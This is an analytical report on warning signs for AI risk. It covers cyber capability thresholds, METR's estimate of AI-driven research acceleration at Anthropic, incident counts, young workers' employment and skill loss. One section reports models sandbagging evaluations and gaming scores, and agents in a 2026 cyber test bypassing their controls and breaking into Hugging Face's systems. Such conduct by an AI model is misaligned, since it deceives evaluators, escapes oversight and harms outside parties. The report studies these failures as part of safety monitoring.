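OpenAI has published thresholds and its planned response to each, and its latest models have reached both thresholds for cyber attacks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the lower threshold, "High", as removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model could reach the upper threshold, "Critical", by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, because staff or intruders could misuse the model before its release.

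On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber risk. OpenAI described the decision as a precaution in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. It confirmed that level on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. Only a small group of testers received the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

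OpenAI made these thresholds more useful by linking each level to a response in advance. It also helped that OpenAI acted in February because it could not rule out the High level, which put the burden of proof on those who thought the model was safe. However, phrases such as "reasonably well-defended" and "many" systems leave room for judgement, and the company making that judgement loses sales if it decides that a model is too dangerous.

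The two levels also came only about seven months apart, so an organisation that needed 18 months to prepare for a Critical model and began when OpenAI declared the first High one would have been 11 months late. If cyber ability doubled every 4.7 months, a lower level would have to be about 1/14 of the upper one to give 18 months' notice. Nobody can check OpenAI's levels against that figure, because OpenAI defines them in words and the British institute measures cyber ability in hours.

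### How much AI speeds up AI research

Companies and evaluators also watch AI's contribution to AI research, partly because faster research would leave less time to respond to every other warning sign than its past doubling time implied. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains that some economic models predict automated research could compress many years of progress into months.

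Anthropic has set a threshold for this danger. Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up the company's research "enough to make two years of progress in one". (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that do the same in turn.) By the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

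In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed. The rise is large, but Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the research went. Suppose a research project consists of tasks that people do one after another, and AI completes 26% of the work instantly. The project would take 74% as long, so it would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or lower, because supervision takes time.

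METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates speed more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though only for well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

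The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR calculated that Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index included models Anthropic had never released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October 2026. Blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an earlier estimate of about 1.7, made before the latest internal models were added.

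That confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of method. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

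METR also had to work out what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one, close to the 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues calculated.

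Other measures from the same company give very different impressions.

| Measure at Anthropic | Result | Weakness as a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Comes from informal polls |
| Share of AI research led by Claude, August 2026 | 26% | Rated by Anthropic's models; not a speed |
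| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, against the earlier rate | 1.9 times | Depends on the method, and the benchmarks are filling up |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the first figure but calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The second figure comes from polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR gave it little weight. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them. But a team can set up ten experiments in an afternoon and still wait weeks for computers to run them, or learn nothing from any of them. A government that relied on the most dramatic measure would have raised the alarm far too early, but waiting until Claude led most research might have been too late.

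### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version of its report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that an overall figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

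METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before serious danger. Cotra went further and wrote that, on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the models had crossed the threshold.

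Much of the disagreement arises because the threshold, "two years of progress in one", doesn't specify which earlier period counts as normal, which models to include or what to do when the result is uncertain. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have triggered a response under a rule to act once a speed-up of 2 can no longer be excluded, but not yet under a rule to act once the whole interval lies above 2. Anthropic could have chosen either rule before it had any results, when nobody knew which one would be more convenient.

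The case also shows how hard it is to check a developer that measures itself. METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and did not account for the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially before automating it fully. To its credit, Anthropic then gave METR much more access.

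But Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's account, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the danger. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

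His argument has some force, since publishing details of how to speed up research could defeat the purpose of monitoring it. A government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could check the evidence without publishing it. METR could not force Anthropic to provide anything, and halfway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

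### False alarms

When a danger is rare, most of a warning sign's alarms can be false, as with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's writing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 50 new developments is dangerous, and that a warning sign catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also fires on 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 developments, the sign catches 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and fires on 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct.

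The sign is still useful. An alarm raises the chance of danger from 2% to 14%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.5%, since only 4 of the 886 developments that set off no alarm are dangerous. An official should not ban a product on a 14% chance of danger without considering how bad the harm would be, but could reasonably order a closer inspection. If the inspection is as accurate as the first test and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it will confirm about 13 of the 16 dangerous cases and 10 of the 98 harmless ones. More than half of the confirmed alarms will then be correct, but the two tests together will now miss more than a third of the dangerous developments.

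The mistakes are often related. Two benchmarks that both favour tidy problems may give misleading results for the same model, in which case the second adds little. For example, Cotra's reading and METR's review of Anthropic's threshold draw on much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

Repeating a test also makes false alarms more likely. In the voice-cloning example, the threshold was 20 passes in 200 calls. Software that really passes 8% of the time should stay below that threshold, but it would still reach 20 passes by chance in about 18% of rounds. Over four rounds in a year, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 55%. The panel could make a second round of calls before the regulator acts, though this would cause a short delay.

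### Tests that models recognise and thresholds that move

A warning sign can fail to appear if a model behaves differently when tested. METR has collected examples of *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its real ability, and of models finding ways to score well without doing the task. If a model's measured time horizon is half its true one, the warning comes one doubling late, which is four months at the recent rate. Testers would need other ways to find the concealed ability, such as comparing test results with what the company's own staff can get the model to do.

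A test can also be dangerous itself. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation bypassed their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Tests of hacking ability therefore need containment that can hold even models that are better at hacking than the testers expected.

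Developers can change a threshold, change the response it requires, or drop a whole risk category, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy removed a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor. Removing a required response can matter as much as raising a threshold, because a model may then cross the threshold without anyone having to act.

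Some changes are necessary, since a test that nearly every new model passes no longer works as a warning sign. METR had good reason to replace its tasks in 2026, but the new tasks also changed its estimate of how fast AI was improving. To make the change easier to judge, it published older models' results on the revised set so readers could compare them with the newest models. A company that revises a threshold could similarly publish results under both versions for at least one round of testing. If a model is already close to the threshold, the company could also ask an outside body to approve the change before anyone sees the next result.

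## Measuring effects on society after release

Once people are using a model, assessors can measure its effects on them, but they have to separate those effects from other changes in the same years. A monitoring system needs five things to do this, and a hypothetical case of voice cloning shows why.

- A baseline. Banks need figures for phone fraud from before the software came out.
- A stable definition. If police start counting failed attempts as fraud, the total rises even though criminals have done nothing new.
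- A count of use as well as of harm. A thousand thefts would be far more worrying among a million cloned voices than among a billion.
- A comparison group. Fraud against customers of banks that never accepted voices as proof of identity helps to show how much fraud would have grown anyway.
- Access to companies' data. Only the seller of the software knows how many voices its customers have copied.

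### Incident records

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. It lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report* (2026). This 55% rise doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by about 22% (1.55/2 ≈ 0.78). The rate would have risen only if use grew by less than 55%.

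The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and what share of the harms somebody reports. Each row below gives an invented set of changes in these factors that would produce the same 55% rise.

| Use of AI | Harm per use | Share of harms recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Falls by 22% | Unchanged |
| Doubles | Unchanged | Falls by 22% |
| Doubles | Halves | Rises by 55% |
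| Unchanged | Rises by 55% | Unchanged |

AI became safer to use in the first and third rows, stayed equally safe in the second and became more dangerous in the fourth. Nobody can distinguish these cases using only the database. A researcher could estimate the share of harms it records by collecting cases from another source, such as court files, and checking how many of them the database includes. If it included 120 of 1,000 AI-related court cases from 2024 and 186 of 1,000 from 2025 (invented figures), better recording could account for the whole rise. Court cases attract more publicity than most harms, though, so the database would probably include a smaller share of all harms.

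A count of incidents also doesn't measure their size. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) gives two examples from the database, a faked video of Ukraine's president surrendering and American prisons' use of AI to monitor inmates' calls. The video was a single event, while the monitoring could affect many people every day. According to the same page, the database's editors also keep revising the figures for past years. The most recent year is likely to be the least complete, so analysts should compare totals recorded equally long after each year ended, for example six months.

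The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, counts differently. Its monitor automatically collects news articles about AI and groups those that cover the same event. It includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm, as well as incidents. For example, its list for September 2026 contains a speech in which China's minister of state security warned about AI and national security. AI News reports that the monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Because the two totals measure different things, it would be a mistake to add them together or treat one as a correction of the other.

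According to the OECD, AI incidents have attracted more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by the amount of AI news helps correct for journalists' growing interest in AI, but not for growing use of AI. The share would also fall if newspapers printed more articles about AI companies' profits while the number of incidents stayed the same.

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the OECD's reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while the problem gets worse. If the press covers 30 privacy incidents out of 100 in one year and 45 out of 300 in the next, privacy's share halves from 30% to 15%, although the number of covered privacy incidents rises by half.

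Stanford HAI publishes the data behind its AI Index, so the index is a convenient place to find many data series. But most of its figures come from other sources, and its chart of AI incidents has the same gaps as the database it draws on. Anyone using a figure from the index should check what the original source counted.

### Jobs for young workers

Economists still disagree about what employment records show, even though these are far more complete than incident records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll data from ADP, whose client firms employ more than 26 million American workers. They follow a fixed set of firms with a combined 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They rank occupations by *exposure*, an estimate of how far language models could take over the tasks involved, divide them into five groups, and compare how employment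 in each group has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This was mostly because firms hired fewer newcomers, not because they dismissed young staff. Young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them.

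Older, experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap. They should have suffered too if those occupations were simply having a few bad years. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. However, a general slowdown in hiring would also hurt beginners most, because people who already have jobs don't need to be hired.

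Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and then 16%, using a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm. By the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The older figures can't be compared directly with these because the method changed.

They describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect, for several reasons. One is that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Their position relative to the least exposed occupations rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30, so about 13 points of the fall only reversed the boom. The other 17 or so are harder to dismiss, because the decline continued for more than three years after exposed occupations had returned to their earlier position.

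Adjusting for education also changes the estimate considerably. Young workers' employment grew about 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the gap falls to about 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. The smaller figure is more accurate if pandemic disruption to colleges hurt graduates independently of AI. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

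Finally, ADP's clients may not represent the country. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The margin of error for the survey's gap includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of this. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), which uses government administrative records, is closer to the ADP result. It finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state.

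### Remote work as a rival explanation

Office jobs that AI could do can often be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that studies of AI exposure have partly measured the effects of remote work. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners at a distance, so a firm that goes remote has a reason to prefer experienced staff, even if it never adopts AI.

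Lambert and Schindler analyse 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Occupations that rank high for AI exposure also tend to rank high for remote work, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They estimate how exposure to AI and exposure to remote work relate to the share of new hires who are junior, first separately and then together. The figures below are changes in that share, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average.

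| Exposure | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |

When researchers leave out remote work, the estimated effect of AI exposure includes part of the effect of remote work. In a simple model with both exposures on the same scale, the separate estimate for AI equals *a* + *rb*, where *a* is the joint estimate for AI, *b* is the joint estimate for remote work and *r* is the correlation between the exposures in the hiring data. The table implies that *r* is about 0.66, and −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42) is about −1.35, which matches the separate estimate apart from rounding. More than two-thirds of the apparent AI effect therefore came from the correlation between AI exposure and remote work.

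Such a comparison tends to favour whichever exposure researchers have measured better. Lambert and Schindler tested this with simulated data in which AI was the true cause but half the variation in its measure was random noise. The analysis wrongly attributed the effect to remote work in only 4.8% of the simulations. This is reassuring about random errors but not about systematic ones, such as ratings that miss the occupations where firms use AI. Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later reduced their junior share by about one percentage point compared with similar firms.

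Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different answer from the ADP data. Adjusting for remote work reduces their 18-point gap only to about 15 points. They also find the pattern in exposed jobs that people can rarely do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They attribute the disagreement to the difference in data, since Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and job advertisements. The studies also define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by position and work history.

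### No spike in graduate unemployment

If AI were keeping many graduates out of work, their unemployment rate should have risen by the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the government's monthly household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had finished studying, and compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the four previous years. Comparing the same months matters because this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in the summer than in the rest of the year.

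Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among young graduates, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Official figures exclude people who want a job but haven't recently looked for one, so Fairlie and Wu added them. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment was related to how suitable an occupation was for remote work.

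The lack of a spike in unemployment limits how large AI's effect could have been, but it does not rule out a small one. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* puts recent graduates' average summer unemployment rate since 2022 at between 6.3% and 7.8%. If the survey reached 1,000 such graduates (an invented number) and 7% were unemployed, the margin of error would be about 1.6 points, so a true rise of one point could easily go unnoticed.

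The finding is also compatible with a 19% employment gap. Suppose that of 100 young people, 50 work in exposed jobs, 45 work in other jobs and 5 are unemployed. Employers then cut five exposed jobs, and the people who would have filled them find other work. Exposed employment falls 10%, from 50 to 45, while other employment rises 11%, from 45 to 50. Exposed employment has fallen 19% relative to other employment (0.90/1.11 = 0.81), but unemployment is still 5%.

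Each person who switches affects the gap twice, by shrinking the exposed group and enlarging the comparison group. The gap would correctly measure how young people's jobs had changed but exaggerate how many had lost the chance to work. The real figures look somewhat like this example. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only 1.9%, although every older group grew. Neither study shows whether the young people who switched ended up in worse jobs.

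### What would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would come from firms that adopted AI or remote work but not both. Suppose the junior share of hires fell by 2 percentage points at firms with neither, 3 at firms with AI only, 8 at firms with remote work only and 9 at firms with both. AI would then account for one point of the decline and remote work for six. A researcher who had data only on firms with both and firms with neither would see a seven-point difference but could not tell how much was due to each.

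ADP removes firms' identities from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot match the records to information on which firms use AI. They compared states instead and found the sharpest declines where people use Claude most. This is weak evidence for the AI explanation, because those states may also have more remote workers. Even data on individual firms would be hard to interpret, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A struggling firm might buy AI and stop hiring beginners, both to save money.

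Timing can also help separate AI's effects from other causes. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming says junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release. AI cannot have started that decline, though it may have deepened it later. Another possible cause is interest rates, which began rising in March 2022. But the gap kept widening after they had stopped rising and begun to fall, which counts against them as the main cause.

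The explanations also lead to different predictions. If remote work is the cause, junior hiring should recover at firms that bring staff back to the office, even if they use more AI. If AI is the cause, the gap should keep widening as firms automate more work, including in jobs where everyone already works on site. A complete national record of employment by age and occupation would show whether young people had merely moved to firms outside ADP's sample. There is good evidence that large firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed office jobs, but it is not yet known how much of the decline is due to AI.

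### When the survey question changes

Testing these predictions requires knowing how many firms use AI. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about this every two weeks. In November 2025, it broadened its question from whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether they used it in "any business function". Measured adoption nearly doubled to 18%, according to *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, an article by Ramp, which sells expense-management software.

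The change was sensible, because a firm that used AI only to answer customers' emails or prepare its accounts could truthfully have said no to the old question. But the old and new results can't be compared directly, because many of the firms that now said yes had already been using AI for some time. A government shutdown made comparison harder by interrupting the survey just before the new wording came in. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* reports that staff collected no data from 1 October to 13 November 2025. The writer Dror Poleg rightly plots the two wordings as separate series.

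The mistake could affect other measures. An analyst who treated the near-doubling as real growth in AI use would calculate that AI incidents per user had fallen by about a fifth. That apparent improvement would come entirely from a change in the wording of a question.

When a statistical office rewords a survey question, it can link the old and new results by asking a random half of its sample the old version and the other half the new one for a few months. If, hypothetically, 10% said yes to the old wording and 17% to the new, analysts could multiply earlier results by 1.7 to make them roughly comparable. This conversion would be less reliable for dates further from the test, because the use of AI for emails and accounts, which only the new wording counts, may have grown faster than its use in making products.

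Even when a survey's wording stays the same, "adoption" can mean several things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Neither figure measures how much AI a firm uses, so a company where one clerk occasionally consults a chatbot counts the same as an equally large company that has automated its call centre.

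### Usage data, dashboards and a proposed EU unit

AI companies have much more data on how people use AI than any survey could collect. Anthropic's Economic Index estimates what share of conversations with Claude concern each occupation's tasks. It also distinguishes conversations in which people hand Claude a task from those in which they work on it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this distinction to find that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over. That makes AI a more plausible cause, because remote work would not obviously produce the same pattern.

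These data cover one company's customers, and Claude itself classifies the conversations. The March 2025 release covered only consumer use, while later releases also include use by other companies' software. A conversation about bookkeeping might come from a bookkeeper or from a shop owner who has stopped paying one, and the two cases would affect employment very differently.

Stanford's Digital Economy Lab has launched a set of AI Economic Indicators to track such changes continuously. According to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the lab's Canaries Dashboard will update the main ADP results every month. Outsiders can download results for each occupation but not the payroll records behind them, so they can look for new trends more easily than they can check the analysis. ADP also helps fund the lab and may review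 the research to protect confidential information.

An article in Social Europe proposes a unit in the European Commission's employment department to monitor AI's effects on work. The proposal follows a workshop in Brussels where economists, civil servants and civil society groups chose four priority indicators: vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in firms' structure caused by AI, and the share of national income that goes to workers. According to the article, the Yale Budget Lab's monthly tracker covers only the United States, with no European equivalent, and some dashboards from the EU's vocational training agency still show figures from 2024.

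| Source or indicator | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage data | Which tasks people bring to Claude, and whether they hand them over | Use of rival models; whether anyone lost work |
| Canaries Dashboard | A gap that widens or narrows within months | The cause; jobs at firms outside the sample; changes in bonuses |
| Junior vacancies | Falling demand for beginners, before it affects unemployment | AI's share of the fall; whether employers intend to fill the posts |
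| Exposure and adoption by occupation | Where effects are likely to appear first | Whether workers lose jobs or become more productive |
| Changes in firms' structure | Firms that remove junior layers of staff | Whether AI or remote work caused the change |
| Workers' share of national income | A broad shift of income from workers to owners | Early effects on small groups; the cause |

Junior vacancies would probably be the first of the EU unit's four indicators to change, since firms can stop advertising long before they dismiss anyone. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling, which could hide a fall in hiring. The proposed unit would therefore also need records of actual hires. Workers may also experience closer surveillance or a faster pace of work well before any of these numbers change, and the proposal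 calls for measures of job quality and qualitative research in workplaces.

### What companies disclose

An outside body cannot calculate harm per use if AI companies keep their usage figures private. The proposal for an EU unit would require these companies to give researchers continuous access to usage data to compare with what firms and workers report. Until this is required, AI companies decide what to publish, and they have a commercial interest in making AI look widespread and inevitable.

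The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. If companies are revealing less, outside monitors will find it harder to learn who uses a model and for what, and therefore to distinguish a rise in harm from a rise in use. Almost all leading developers publish capability scores, but Stanford HAI finds that they report few results from safety and fairness tests, so published test results don't make up for the missing information.

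The index's average could fall because companies disclose less, because the scorers ask harder questions, or because they add more secretive companies. If five companies scored 58 each and the scorers then added three that scored 10, the average would drop to 40 even though the original five scores had not changed. To measure any drop in disclosure, an analyst should compare only the companies scored in both years, on the questions that both editions share.

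## Following the same people for months or years

Employment records and incident counts describe groups whose members keep changing, which can hide what happens to each person. In a made-up example, ten translators average 70 points in a test of unaided translation, and each of them loses 5 points over the next year. Two who started at 55 then leave, and their employer replaces them with two who score 75. The average is again 70, although every translator who stayed got worse. To find the loss, a researcher has to test the same people twice.

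### Four groups of effects

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, define longitudinal effects as those that appear only after prolonged use of a chatbot, or grow stronger with it. They sort them into four groups:

- Social and emotional effects, such as loneliness or emotional dependence on the chatbot.
- Cognitive effects, such as losing a skill after handing the work over.
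- Epistemic effects, which are changes in what people believe, such as a gradual shift in opinion or a growing delusion.
- Clinical effects, such as addictive use or a mental illness that the chatbot causes or worsens.

Some harms in these groups can happen in one conversation, and testers can look for those before release. A longitudinal study is necessary when the harm is a change in the person. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. If all ten mentions come in one evening, the user may just be curious, but if they are spread over ten weekly sessions, the user may be getting worse. The two records contain about the same amount of text, so an evaluator who ignores the dates can't tell them apart.

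AI researchers have paid little attention to such changes. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. They found 10 on threats to cognitive and mental health, and none on loss of skill. Their search did not cover medical journals, which have published some of the best evidence. They suggest that AI researchers neglect these harms partly because damage to someone's thinking is hard to identify early, whereas developers can recognise a violent text by reading it.

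### Three sources of data

Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of collecting evidence over time. Randomised trials can show that a chatbot caused a change, but they typically last only weeks. Participants also drop out, and they may behave differently when they know that researchers are recording them.

Field studies observe people using AI for their own purposes. They can cover far more people over longer periods, but other events in users' lives make it hard to tell which changes AI caused. AI companies hold most of the data, although some research projects now ask users to donate anonymised copies of their conversations.

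The third source is simulated users, which are language models that play people with given characters through a series of conversations. Researchers can expose a simulated user to a chatbot that encourages delusions without endangering anybody. However, long simulations tend to become unrealistic, and they can't reveal kinds of harm that are absent from the model's training data. A simulated student also has no skill to lose, so if its answers get worse, researchers learn what the model predicts about students and still need to test real ones.

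In studies of real people, researchers mostly measure loneliness or dependence with questionnaires. Some instead use a model to estimate them from what people write. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a person who never mentions a problem may still have it.

### Persistence after a quarter of an hour

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. The experiments tested whether the kind of harm that might build up over years can begin at all, but they were not longitudinal, as each session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes.

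In the first experiment, 354 people worked on fraction problems. For the first 12 problems, 191 of them had an AI assistant that had the answers. Liu and colleagues then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues interpreted skipping as giving up.

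This comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. If we guess that everyone excluded would have solved 30% of the final problems, including them would lower the scores to 62% without AI and 56% with it, shrinking the gap from 17 points to 6.

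Liu and colleagues fixed the flaw in a second experiment with 667 people, whom they tested before giving anyone AI. The gap was 6 points (71% against 77%). It matches the corrected figure only by luck, since the 30% was a guess, but the smaller gap suggests that the exclusions had exaggerated the first result. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could be due to chance. In a third experiment, 201 people answered questions about reading passages. Those who had used AI solved 76% of the final problems and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

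How well people later worked alone seemed to depend on how they had used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems by themselves. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more determined ones may have preferred hints, which could explain the difference. The groups' similar scores in the earlier test make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

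The design of the AI could also make a difference. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor, which supported students' own work, partly prevented this harm, but that is not evidence of a lasting gain. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that tutoring software improves learning, all of it from systems that predate generative AI. To compare a tutor fairly with an assistant that gives answers, researchers need to test both groups of students without AI, and test them again weeks later.

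### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 expert doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after, on days when it was off. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval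 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from before and after the software was introduced, so chance did not decide which patients were in each group. The study is easy to mistake for a randomised one because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial, in which the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes the study as a non-randomised comparison. The review's search found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

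Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients also differed somewhat, although adjusting for their age and sex hardly changed the result.

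The decline was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as would happen if chance had raised their rates in the three months beforehand. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, who saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

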